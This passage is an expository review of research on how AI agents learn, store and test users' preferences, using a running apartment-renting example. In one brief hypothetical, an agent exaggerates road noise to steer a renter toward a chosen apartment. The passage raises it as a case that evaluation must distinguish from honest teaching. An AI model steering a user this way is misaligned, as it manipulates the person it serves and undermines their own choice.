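Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers repeatedly left out one of a person's choices, fitted the model to the others and used it to predict the missing choice.

A third of the participants in each experiment only made choices, and for them the researchers compared the ten named dimensions with ten random combinations of the 4,096 numbers. For the rest, who also edited sentences, the researchers compared the named dimensions with and without the edits. These participants also saw two summaries of their preferences and rated on a six-point scale which they preferred. Everyone rated a prediction from each of the two models being compared, on choices where the models usually disagreed. Positive numbers in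 the table favour the named dimensions in the first row for each subject, and the edits in the other two rows.

| | Accuracy (percentage points) | Preference for the summary | Difference in rating of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: named dimensions | +8.1 | not analysed | +1.46 |
| Dilemmas: confirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas: choose a level | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
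| Films: named dimensions | +6.8 | not analysed | +2.17 |
| Films: confirm or remove | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films: choose a level | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the −0.7.

The largest gains came from the named dimensions, before anyone made edits. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten combinations that capture the most variation between options. Describing preferences in words that people can check therefore did not reduce accuracy.

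The edits helped less, and on films, confirming or removing sentences didn't help at all. This may be because people tend to say yes, as Barari and colleagues' respondents did, and a user who confirms everything adds nothing to what the choice already implied. But the same procedure gave the best result on dilemmas, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Yet people who confirmed or removed sentences about films clearly preferred the summary that used their edits and rated its prediction as more accurate. So an agent's developers can't rely on users' approval to show that a profile has improved.

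The gap between approval and accuracy was wider than it appears in the table. The accuracy figures there use settings the researchers tuned afterwards on other participants' data, while the summaries people saw used settings fixed before the experiment. With those original settings, the edits raised accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and by 0.1 and 0.5 points on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to choose μ for any new topic.

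With the original settings, choosing levels on dilemmas raised accuracy by 5.7 points for simulated participants but by only 1.1 points for real ones, so relying on simulated participants would have overstated the gain.

After a few choices, the estimate that included the edits was much more accurate than the one that didn't, but the difference disappeared as choices accumulated. An apartment agent that has only two or three choices to learn from before it must act might therefore gain more from edits than these averages suggest.

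### Forty choices and an explanation

Explanations may add little when an agent has many well-chosen comparisons. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities how a system for allocating donor hearts should balance six outcomes, including years of life gained per heart and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list.

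Each question compared two sets of results. In one, option B gave 0.7 more years of life per heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 95 fewer transplants. People could choose either option or say it was too close to call.

The questions were about results because a choice between two patients combines what someone wants with their beliefs about how to achieve it. Similarly, a renter who asks to live near a station may only want a short commute, and may be wrong about which stations provide one.

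Every answer rules out some sets of weights. The program chose each of its first 30 questions to cut through the middle of the remaining possibilities, then switched to a slower method that is guaranteed to reach a chosen level of precision if the answers are consistent. The 26 people who finished needed between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40, which is more than most renters would answer about apartments. Those who gave up did so after about eight questions.

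Everyone then answered ten more questions, picked at random. The fitted weights predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% excluding those that people had called too close. Most errors were on near ties. If a prediction also counts as correct when the two options' utilities are within 0.1 of each other, the 80% rises to 94%.

Thirteen people had also explained some of their choices in writing. For this group, Zilberstein and colleagues compared the weighted sum with three ways of using a language model. The first gave the model the person's choices and explanations. The second also gave it the fitted weights. The third used the weighted sum when it clearly favoured one option, and the second method otherwise.

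| What the prediction used | GPT-5.4 mini | Mistral 7B | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and explanations | 64.6% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus the fitted weights | 72.3% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Combination | 74.6% | 77.7% | 77.7% |

The weighted sum alone got 82.3% right, more than any of these methods, and the language models did better when given the weights. But there were only 130 answers, ten from each of 13 people, and the best language model got just four fewer right than the weighted sum.

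The study leaves the effect of explanations unknown, because the language models always had them when making predictions. It also didn't test turning the explanations into a prior for the weights, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did with edits. The result agrees with OPEN and *Agentic-Priors*, where statistical models also made better use of a person's choices than language models did.

The two studies of choices and reasons are compatible. The six objectives for heart transplants were known in advance, and every question showed all of them as numbers, so there was little doubt about what people could be responding to. Film choices are much more open to interpretation, and people made only half as many of them as transplant choices.

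### Preferences stored as rules

An agent can store what it has learned as written rules instead of coefficients. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tested an early system of this kind on simulated users. The system inferred rules from examples of a user's work and split each rule into parts, so that a part about using emojis could be kept even if the rest was wrong. A language model then scored each part against several examples, from −2 (strong contradiction) to 2 (strong support), and the system dropped parts with a low average score.

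Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe CLIPR, which gets its rules from conversation and uses later choices to correct them. It looks through examples of the decisions it will face, such as which drink to bring, and asks about preferences that would affect them. One user said they always wanted cold drinks and avoided caffeine in the afternoon. CLIPR wrote:

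- Always serve drinks cold.
- Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine.

The user accepts each of CLIPR's later decisions or names the one they wanted. If accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, CLIPR can ask another question and propose revised rules. It adopts them only if they would have done at least as well as the old ones on recent decisions the user has judged.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this safeguard by having a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 resulting revisions, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the safeguard.

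In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked up to five questions and then made decisions in 55 kitchen scenarios. The study compared CLIPR with GATE, which keeps the whole conversation instead of writing rules, and with CIPHER, an older method that learns from corrections to its decisions.

| | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 scenarios similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 41 less familiar scenarios | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

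CLIPR's lead over GATE was statistically significant only in the familiar scenarios. When a simulated user answered the questions and GATE could ask 15, GATE got all the familiar scenarios right and CLIPR got 94.6% right. Compiling a conversation into rules therefore isn't always an advantage.

Participants found CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating than the other two methods, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules accurately represented their preferences. The film experiment is a reason to treat that agreement with caution. The study used a fixed preference profile for all three methods, and its scenarios had predetermined right answers. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well each method recovered a known set of preferences, and are weaker evidence of what people would choose in their own kitchens.

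Rules are easy to read and edit, and they can express limits that a weighted sum can't. But an apartment agent can't tell from the rule "prefer short commutes" whether the renter would pay $400 a month to save 20 minutes. The agent would do better to keep the renter's limits as rules and the trade-offs as numbers.

### Reviewing a stored profile

Users have to see a profile before they can correct it, and some may find that uncomfortable. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their chat histories, using a tool that linked each inference to the messages behind it. The inferences covered goals, interests, habits, personality, relationships and identity, which is much more than an apartment agent needs.

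The participants rated 215 inferences. They chose about half of these themselves, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their interest at 4.3, their comfort at 4.0 and how upset they felt at 1.7. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. Participants rated 22 of the inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. When one participant pasted in a job advertisement, the model treated details from it as facts about that participant. It also treated another participant's single request as a habit. An apartment agent could easily make the same kind of mistake about a renter who once searched on behalf of a friend.

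Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, such as one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity. People wanted to limit who could use these inferences, since there was nothing to correct. They were also less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average comfort score of 1.7) than with intrusive ones they had expected (3.2).

Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. About half of the participants found such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertisers, so the last figure may change as the tools become familiar. The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI.

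The participants' requests would be practical for an apartment agent to meet:

- **Evidence:** the agent shows which messages or choices led to each inference, so the renter can see whether it misread a remark or relied on too little.
- **Correction:** the renter can change or delete an inference.
- **Restriction:** the agent keeps an inference for its own use but doesn't pass it on.
- **Expiry:** an inference tied to one task disappears when the task is over.
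- **Approval:** the agent asks before it shares an inference with anyone else.

Approval matters to renters because a landlord who knew they would pay $29 a month for every minute saved could raise the rent accordingly. But asking permission for everything would burden renters, and Monteiro and colleagues leave open how to balance the two.

### Users who don't know yet

To correct a profile, users also need to have preferences about the things it describes. A first-time renter may have no view on double glazing or heating systems, and so can't sensibly confirm or remove a sentence about them. Saracay and colleagues argue that agents wrongly treat users as experts who will reveal complete preferences if asked enough questions, and that agents should also teach people enough to form preferences.

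A distinction borrowed from economics separates features by what people need before they can judge them. People can usually state a maximum price straight away, but they may need examples before they know what style they like, and an explanation before they can choose between two fabrics. In the sweater study described earlier, gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for all 25 participants, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of things to explain.

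Saracay and colleagues tested whether agents teach people what they need to know by having five language models help simulated shoppers find clothes, films and books. The shoppers started with only a few preferences and gained others when the agent asked, showed or explained the right thing. At the end, the agent recommended five items and the shopper picked one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when given the shopper's full preferences at the start, but after five turns of conversation the shopper got the right item 28% of the time.

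Part of the problem was that shoppers didn't always recognise the right item when they saw it. GPT-5.2 recommended the right clothes 65% of the time, but shoppers picked them only 56% of the time. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. Describing the examples more fully raised GPT-4.1 mini's success rate from 36% to 46%. Newer models may do better. Real shoppers may also learn differently, since the simulated ones formed a preference after one helpful remark and never changed their minds.

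The benchmark can score the agents because each shopper has a right answer, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. Everything the shopper learns brings them closer to that item, so they are discovering preferences that already exist. If people construct preferences as they go, as Slovic argues, there may be no such item, and a test of the agent needs another standard.

The renter's earlier wishes are an obvious standard for judging the agent's recommendation, but using them would count useful teaching as a mistake. The renter's form ranked A above B until noise was added to the list. Suppose noise came up only because the agent explained what a main road sounds like at night. Recommending B would then be wrong by the original form but right by what the renter wants now. However, it would also match what the renter wants now if the agent had exaggerated the noise to steer the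 renter towards B.

The agent can make the change easier to judge by keeping both sets of weights and a record of what it showed or said in between. In this example, rent, commute and size still count in the same proportions as before, so the renter has added an objective without contradicting anything in the form. If rent had fallen from first place to last after a conversation about noise, the change would need a closer look. It wouldn't prove the agent had done anything wrong, because people sometimes learn things that overturn their priorities.

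A safeguard like CLIPR's has the same difficulty. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same while the agent is in use, so the check is meant to catch misunderstandings, not changes of mind. If the renter had accepted several cheap apartments on main roads before learning about the noise, a new rule against main roads would do worse on those decisions, and CLIPR would reject it. An agent that uses such a check should ask the renter whether the old decisions still count.

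## Testing whether inferences match stated wishes

An agent's estimate of what a renter cares about can sound sensible to the renter and still be wrong, so its developers need an independent check. They can ask the renter to fill in a form, hidden from the agent, saying how much weight each feature of an apartment deserves. The agent estimates the same weights from conversation alone, and the developers compare the two. The apartment the renter finally takes would also be good evidence, but it is less practical to use because people seldom move and a single choice fits many different sets of weights.

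A close match would show that the agent can infer stated wishes from ordinary talk, but not that the renter would act on them. A full test therefore also has the agent predict some of the renter's choices that it hasn't seen.

### Comparing the weights and the decision

Whether renters fill in the form or have the conversation first, the first can influence the second. A renter who repeats the form's options in the conversation, for example, makes the agent look more perceptive than it is. Developers can therefore give half the renters the form first and the other half the conversation first, or leave a few days between the two.

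The form also has to produce usable weights. Importance ratings often don't, because they cluster near the top of the scale. A fixed budget prevents this. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young social media users divided a set number of coins among posts to show what they wanted more of in their feeds. A renter who puts five of ten coins on rent, three on the commute and two on size has stated weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Coins, like ratings, are hard to interpret if nobody specifies how much the rent or commute could vary, so developers should first show renters the range for each objective.

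Suppose the renter gives those weights on the form, and the agent infers 0.35 for rent, 0.50 for the commute and 0.15 for the third objective from the renter's remark about a commute they "couldn't do". The agent gets the top objective wrong, since the renter ranked rent first on the form. Its weights are off by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, or 0.133 on average. To find out whether this matters, the developers apply both sets of weights to the same apartments.

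| | Rent | Commute | Size | Score by stated weights | Score by inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment E | $1,280 (0.9) | 43 min (0.3) | 55 m² (0.5) | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Apartment F | $1,600 (0.5) | 23 min (0.8) | 55 m² (0.5) | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The agent would pick F. By the stated weights, F is worth 0.05 less than E, which to this renter is the same as paying $80 more a month in rent.

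An average error of 0.133 in the weights doesn't always lead to a worse choice. If the agent had inferred 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its average error would be the same, but it would have the right top objective and pick E. The loss also depends on which apartments are available. If the list contained only A and B from the earlier example, the original mistake would cause a loss of 0.10. Developers should therefore average the loss over many realistic lists and report it next to the error in the weights.

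Agents usually show several apartments, so the rest of the order matters too. The stated weights rank the four apartments E, F, A, B, and the inferred weights rank them F, E, B, A. The two orders agree on four of the six pairs.

Counting pairs this way gets harder when the user has no preference between two options. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants protection from rain and would be equally happy with an umbrella or a raincoat. An agent that always picks the raincoat violates none of this person's preferences but adds one they don't have. Karnysheva and colleagues call an agent partially aligned if it respects every strict preference, and fully aligned if it also respects every tie. For a renter who is indifferent between two apartments, partial alignment is probably enough when the agent recommends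 only one. An agent that filters a long list should also respect ties, because it could otherwise hide options the renter would like just as much.

All of these measures need a baseline, such as the score of an agent that gives every renter the average renter's weights. That agent could score quite well, as average preferences did in the tests of CAPE. Inferring weights from a conversation is only worth the effort if it scores higher than the baseline.

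### A month of chat and a values survey

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) ran a very similar test on people's values. Twenty people chatted casually with an AI companion for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-question survey of 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring for nature.

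On a six-point scale, the model's scores matched people's own scores exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Two sets of random scores would come within one point of each other 44% of the time, and giving everyone the average person's scores would probably do better than random. The correlation between the model's scores and people's own was about 0.58. Part of that correlation may come from values that nearly everybody rates high or low, which a model could guess without reading anyone's chats.

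The model made some of its clearest mistakes on subjects that never came up. One participant rated the security of their country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because it inferred that the participant didn't think about it. Another rated caring for nature at 6, and the model again gave it a 2, although the participant had expected their conversations about meditation to show that they cared.

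Survey answers can also be wrong. Yun and colleagues showed people two charts of their values, one from the survey and one from the model, without revealing which was which. Three quarters of the participants thought the survey chart represented them better. Among the rest, one realised they had misread some of the survey questions, and another thought they had stuck too close to the middle of the scale. A simple comparison of the two charts would count both cases as errors by the model.

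Asking people to settle the disagreement doesn't necessarily help. The participant who had rated national security at 5 began to agree with the model after reading its explanation, saying that they really didn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment. Someone can care about living in a stable country without thinking about it often.

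### An interview scored like a questionnaire

An interviewer can avoid these silences by covering every question on the form. In *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer worked through the General Self-Efficacy Scale, ten statements about a person's confidence in their ability to cope with problems. For each statement, one part of the system decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on, and another worded the question. A third part then picked out the relevant remarks and turned them into a score. Eighteen people did both the interview and the ordinary form, and half did the form first.

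People's overall scores from the interview correlated at 0.58 with their scores on the form. With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.82.

The interview scores were also less consistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well people's answers to questions about the same thing go together, was 0.849 for the form and 0.598 for the interview, out of a maximum of 1. Noise in the scores limits how strongly they can correlate. If the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated, these alphas limit the correlation to about 0.71, so the correlation of 0.58 is better than it looks. But the interview's alpha is very imprecise (the plausible range is 0.22 to 0.82), so the 0.71 limit is too.

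Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the interview and form scores, either overall or on any of the ten statements. This is weak evidence that the two methods agree, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. On the first statement, the reported figures imply that only four people scored differently on the two methods, all in the same direction. The test cannot reach significance with only four differences.

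Even in a large study, individual errors can cancel out and leave no average difference. If an agent swapped two renters' weights, the average weights would be exactly right, but both renters could get the wrong apartment. To show that two methods agree, researchers need to compare the results for each person. They also have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

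The two methods gave different scores for 72 of the 180 combinations of person and statement. Participants reviewed each of these and chose a final score. They chose the interview score in 38 cases (52.8%), kept their answer on the form in 31 and chose a new score in three. Some decided they had underrated themselves, or that their answer on the form contradicted the examples they had given in the interview. Those who kept their original answer often objected that the system had drawn a general conclusion from a single example. One said they had many more examples of not sticking to their goals.

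The 52.8% is close to an even split, and the comparison favoured the interview because participants saw the AI's score next to highlighted evidence and a written justification, while their own answer was just a number. A well-explained profile can convince people without being more accurate, as happened with the edited film profiles. A fairer test would hide the source of each score and give reasons for both or neither.

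ConvScale measured self-efficacy rather than priorities, so its results may not carry over to weights. Someone can feel confident about all ten statements at once, but raising one weight means lowering another, so an agent has to learn how the objectives compare. The interviewer also covered the statements one at a time, which makes scoring easier than in a conversation that switches between topics such as rent, trains and noisy neighbours.

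### How well a survey predicts choices

An agent that reproduced the form perfectly could still choose badly if the form is a poor guide to what people choose. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 readers fill in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, which included rating the importance of twelve qualities, such as rich characters and a surprising plot. The readers then chose between 100 pairs of passages, each passage about 150 words long.

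The best model that used the survey predicted about 62% of choices correctly for readers whose other choices were in its training data, and 63% for new readers. Guessing would get 50%. Some of this accuracy may reflect tastes that most readers share, because the model started from one set of weights for everyone and used the survey only to adjust them.

By contrast, a language model trained on 90 of a reader's own choices predicted 76% of the rest. That figure is inflated, because Chung and colleagues trained the model for ten rounds and kept the version that did best on the test choices. Logistic regression, a simpler method without that selection step, predicted only about 62% from the same 90 choices, no better than the survey. The survey model's figure is probably a little too high as well, because the researchers used test results to decide when to stop training it.

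Chung and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak link between the survey and the choices. The survey may not have covered what mattered in the passages, 60 people may be too few to learn the connection from, or people's answers may contradict how they choose. The passages were also very short, and a reader who loves surprising plots can't find much plot in 150 words.

### What 1,396 people said and rewarded

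Chen and colleagues tested whether the match between people's stated priorities and their behaviour depends on how researchers measure those priorities. They used PRISM, the public dataset from late 2023 that contains the importance ratings of seven qualities described earlier. After giving those ratings, each participant held up to seven conversations, typically six. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers rated by the 1,396 participants.

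Because several models answered the same message, the researchers could compare answers without differences in topic or in people's general generosity getting in the way. They estimated how many rating points people gave for each quality, and allowed this weight to vary with a person's stated priorities:

weight of quality k for person i = βk + γk·Sik

Here βk is the average weight on quality k, and Sik is person i's rating of that quality's importance, measured in standard deviations above or below their own average rating. The coefficient γk measures how much the weight rises with stated priority. It should be positive if people reward the qualities they say matter to them, and near zero if their stated priorities don't predict how they rate.

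Chen and colleagues used three methods to measure how much of each quality an answer had. First, they used simple features of the text, such as cautionary phrases for safety or the density of numbers and names for factuality. Second, they combined twelve text features to best predict people's judgments of each quality. Third, they ignored the text and used other participants' average judgment of the model that wrote the answer.

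| Measure of the quality | Average γ, each measure alone | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature chosen for that quality | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Best combination of twelve text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's judgment of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The coefficients for the single text features are statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those for the other two measures are clearly positive. People who cared more about safety than about the other qualities did not give higher ratings to answers with more cautionary phrases, but they did give somewhat higher ratings to models that other people considered safe. Similarly, renters who say they want a convenient location might not care more than others about the distance to the nearest station, yet still prefer buildings that other tenants describe as convenient.

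Even the strongest link is modest. Its γ of 0.93 is less than one point on a 100-point scale, while a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points.

### Requests about length

The survey did not cover length, although longer answers got much higher ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length added 5.6 points on average. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, while refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.1. A form limited to the seven qualities would therefore miss some of the features that most affected ratings.

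Participants brought up length in their own words when they gave written feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues used word-matching rules to identify requests for shorter or longer answers, and found that these requests predicted how much weight the same people gave to length in other conversations. People who asked more often for shorter answers gave length less weight, by about 0.8 points for each standard deviation in their requests. The link held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations to predict ratings in later ones. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not predict the weight they gave to length.

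This suggests that agents should pay attention to specific complaints. "Too far from the station" may predict a renter's choice better than a high rating for "location". But the analysis was exploratory, and requests made just after a set of ratings had no detectable link to the weight on length in those ratings.

An independent coder read 222 pieces of feedback and agreed with about three quarters of the requests the rules had found. But Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules caught only 22% of all requests for shorter answers and 18% of those for longer ones. They missed indirect requests, such as asking for more examples, which a language model would probably catch more often. Missed requests usually make a link look weaker than it is, so the true link may be stronger, though this isn't certain because the two rules made different numbers of mistakes.

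### Four explanations for a weak match

Chen and colleagues set out four explanations, which can overlap, for why people's stated priorities don't match their behaviour. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that people don't know what they want.

| Explanation | What it would mean for a renter | Evidence from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-insight | The renter doesn't know what drives their choices | Can't be the whole story, since priorities did track qualities as other people judged them |
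| Poor measurement | The developers' measure of "convenient" isn't what the renter means | Well supported: most of the single text features barely tracked people's own judgments of the quality |
| Averaging and general quality | Some buildings are better in every way, and averages over many tenants are less noisy | Probably part of the story, since models that did well on one quality tended to do well on all of them |
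| Dependence on context | The renter's weights change with the situation | Supported: length counted for more after long messages and on controversial topics |

Chen and colleagues tested the third explanation by removing each model's general quality from the judgments. The average γ was still clearly positive, at 0.29. They also paired each priority with judgments of the wrong quality, such as concern for safety with how creative others found the model, and the average fell to about zero. People's priorities therefore carried information about the specific quality they named. However, averages over many judges are more reliable than a single text feature, which could explain some of the difference between the measures.

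The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. If renters lack insight, the agent should rely more on their choices. If the measurement is poor, the agent should ask renters what they mean by "convenient". If their weights change, the agent should ask about the apartment they need now instead of apartments in general.

### How much personal information helped

Chen and colleagues also tested whether information about a person helps predict which of two answers they will rate higher. A model given no information about the person got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding the person's written requests from other conversations raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding information about which language models the person had liked raised it by the same amount, though that gain could be due to chance. None of the ways they tried of using the importance ratings produced a detectable improvement.

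Replacing the basic model with a better one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points. Su and colleagues' hour-long interviews were similarly unhelpful. PRISM-X, which went back to 530 of the PRISM participants two years later, found only marginal gains from training on a person's own ratings.

Yet the estimated weight on length did vary across people, with a standard deviation of 0.17 around an average of 0.23. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates barely correlated (0.02 on average). Simulations that included real differences between people gave correlations almost as low, so six conversations were too few to measure any one person's weights reliably.

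An apartment agent may do better than these results suggest. PRISM's participants talked about whatever they liked and rated broad qualities, whereas rent and commuting time are easy to measure, and one good trade-off question can reveal a lot about how a renter weighs them. Developers should still compare the agent's predictions with those of a good general model, because even a large improvement over a weak one may not come from understanding the individual renter.

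### Right priority, wrong apartment

If a renter gets a bad recommendation, the agent may have misjudged what they want, or it may have understood them and chosen badly. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, used a housing test to distinguish these two errors. Lo invented 150 renters in New York and gave language models 120 real listings for each one, 40 of which met the renter's limits on rent, bedrooms and commuting time. The models had to recommend five listings to each renter. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, broke one of the limits in fewer than 2% of its recommendations.

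Lo then kept each renter and list the same and changed only the sentence about priorities. These are GPT-5.6 Luna's results:

| Instruction | Median rent | Median commute | Monthly rent above the five cheapest suitable listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute matters most, then rent | $3,280 | 12.9 min | $1,251 |
| Rent matters most, then commute | $2,634 | 25.2 min | $606 |
| Minimise rent; use commute only to break ties within $50 | $2,637 | 25.2 min | $611 |

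The model's recommendations reflected the stated priority. When rent came first, they were $646 a month cheaper and about 12 minutes further from work. But they still cost about $600 more than the cheapest suitable options on the list.

With the second instruction, part of that gap could be reasonable, because someone who cares most about rent might still pay a little more for a much shorter commute. The third instruction rules this out, but the gap was just as large. The model had the right objective but didn't find the apartments that best met it.

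Lo used an equivalence test to show that the stricter instruction didn't help. Lo decided in advance that a difference of less than $50 a month wouldn't matter, then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. Across all 150 renters, the two rent-first instructions differed by $3, with a plausible range from −$11 to $18, so they were equivalent for practical purposes. In a subset of 55 renters, the range was −$6 to $54. An ordinary test on that subset would also have found no significant difference, but the data couldn't rule out one large enough to matter. ConvScale had 18 participants, so its data are even less able to rule out such a difference.

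For 39% of GPT-5.6 Luna's recommendations in the main experiment, another listing was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms. The other listing typically cost $900 a month less. Lo could identify these mistakes without knowing the renter's priorities, because the recommended listing was worse under any positive weights on rent, commute and bedrooms, the three attributes Lo measured. The share of such mistakes depended heavily on the list, ranging from 18 to 51% as Lo varied the list's length and its proportion of unsuitable listings. The average rent gap hardly changed, staying between $518 and $564.

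Claude Opus 5, a more expensive model, also responded strongly to the stated priority, but its rent-first recommendations still cost $593 more than the cheapest suitable ones. The length of the list made more difference. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna included the cheapest suitable listing 94% of the time when there were ten to choose from, but only 54% of the time when there were eighty.

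The dollar amounts may not apply to most renters, because the median listing's rent was 1.76 times the median rent for people who had recently moved in New York without rent assistance. The renters were also invented, so the study can't show whether real people would have been happy with the recommendations. Neither limitation affects the main practical lesson that a program should do the sorting once the agent has the rule, leaving the language model to interpret what the renter wants and explain the result.

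Developers can measure the two kinds of error separately by comparing the agent's recommendation with the one its own weights imply. Suppose the agent again infers weights of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, but now chooses among B, E and F and recommends B. By the renter's stated weights, E scores 0.64, F scores 0.59 and B scores 0.45, so B is 0.19 worse than the best option, which is equivalent to losing $304 a month. Of this, $80 is due to the wrong weights, which rank F above E. The other $224 is due to the agent recommending B even though F is $200 cheaper and two minutes closer to work. Sorting the list by the agent's existing weights would save the renter that $224 a month, whereas asking better questions would save at most $80 if the agent kept choosing this badly.

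## Testing stability across questions, contexts and time

Suppose an agent estimates on Monday that cutting a minute from the commute is worth $23 a month to the renter, and on Friday it estimates $15. Apartment B costs $400 a month more than A and saves 20 minutes, so B is the better choice only if a minute is worth more than $20. The agent would therefore recommend B on Monday and A on Friday.

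The agent's figure may have changed because the agent worded its question to the language model differently, or because its developers switched to another model. The renter may also have been talking about a three-month sublet instead of a permanent home, or may have changed their mind. If the wording or the model caused the change, at least one of the two figures is wrong. But the agent would be wrong to keep using the old figure if the renter's situation or wishes have changed.

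### Two ways to ask about the same apartments

Systems like LISTEN-U and LILO fit a utility function to a language model's judgments about a user. This makes sense only if the judgments are self-consistent, meaning that one utility function can reproduce them all. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* with two kinds of question. One asks for the most the user would pay for a single apartment, whose rent isn't given. The other describes two apartments with their rents and asks how much the second apartment's rent would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. The answer is positive if the second apartment could cost more and negative if it would have to cost less.

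If a dollar of rent always counts as a dollar, the two kinds of question are linked:

answer about the pair = (value of B − rent of B) − (value of A − rent of A)

Suppose the model estimates that the renter would pay up to $1,700 for A and up to $2,000 for B. A costs $1,400, which leaves the renter $300 better off, and B costs $1,800, which leaves them $200 better off. A is therefore better by $100, so the answer about the pair should be −$100. But when the agent asks about the pair, the model answers +$60, which favors B. The two results differ by $160, or 10% of the average rent. They also imply different values for the 20 minutes saved: $300 ($15 a minute) from the separate answers and $460 ($23 a minute) from the comparison.

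Ford and colleagues also compared the direct answer about a pair with the sum of the answers along a path between them. If the renter would pay $50 extra to go from A to an apartment halfway between A and B, and another $50 to go from there to B, the direct answer for A and B should be $100.

To test all the answers together, the researchers looked for the apartment values that came closest to reproducing every answer. In the example, the best values are about $1,647 for A and $2,053 for B, and these miss each of the three answers by $53. Each apartment could have any value, so neither the weighted sum nor a missing objective can explain a bad fit. The researchers then used simulations to check whether the misfit was larger than random variation between calls would produce.

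The tests covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three short descriptions of a user's preferences for each, making nine groups of tests. For apartments, one description put low rent first, another put space first, and the third balanced rent, space and commuting. Each of six models answered 300 questions 15 times.

All six models failed the joint test, five of them in all nine groups and Qwen 3.6 in four. The table shows the misfit, which is the typical gap between a model's average answers and the best-fitting values, in dollars and as a share of the average price. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question.

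| | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Question types disagreed | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 87.5% | 10.4% |
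| Qwen 3.6 27B | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Disagreement was common but usually too small to change the choice. Across the six models, the preferred apartment reversed in 6 of 108 comparisons. Ford and colleagues counted a reversal only when both results were clearly different from zero, so close choices like the one in the example could reverse more often. Qwen's low rate of disagreement may reflect answers that varied more from call to call, which makes a real disagreement harder to detect. It probably doesn't reflect better judgment, since Qwen's misfit was as large as the others'.

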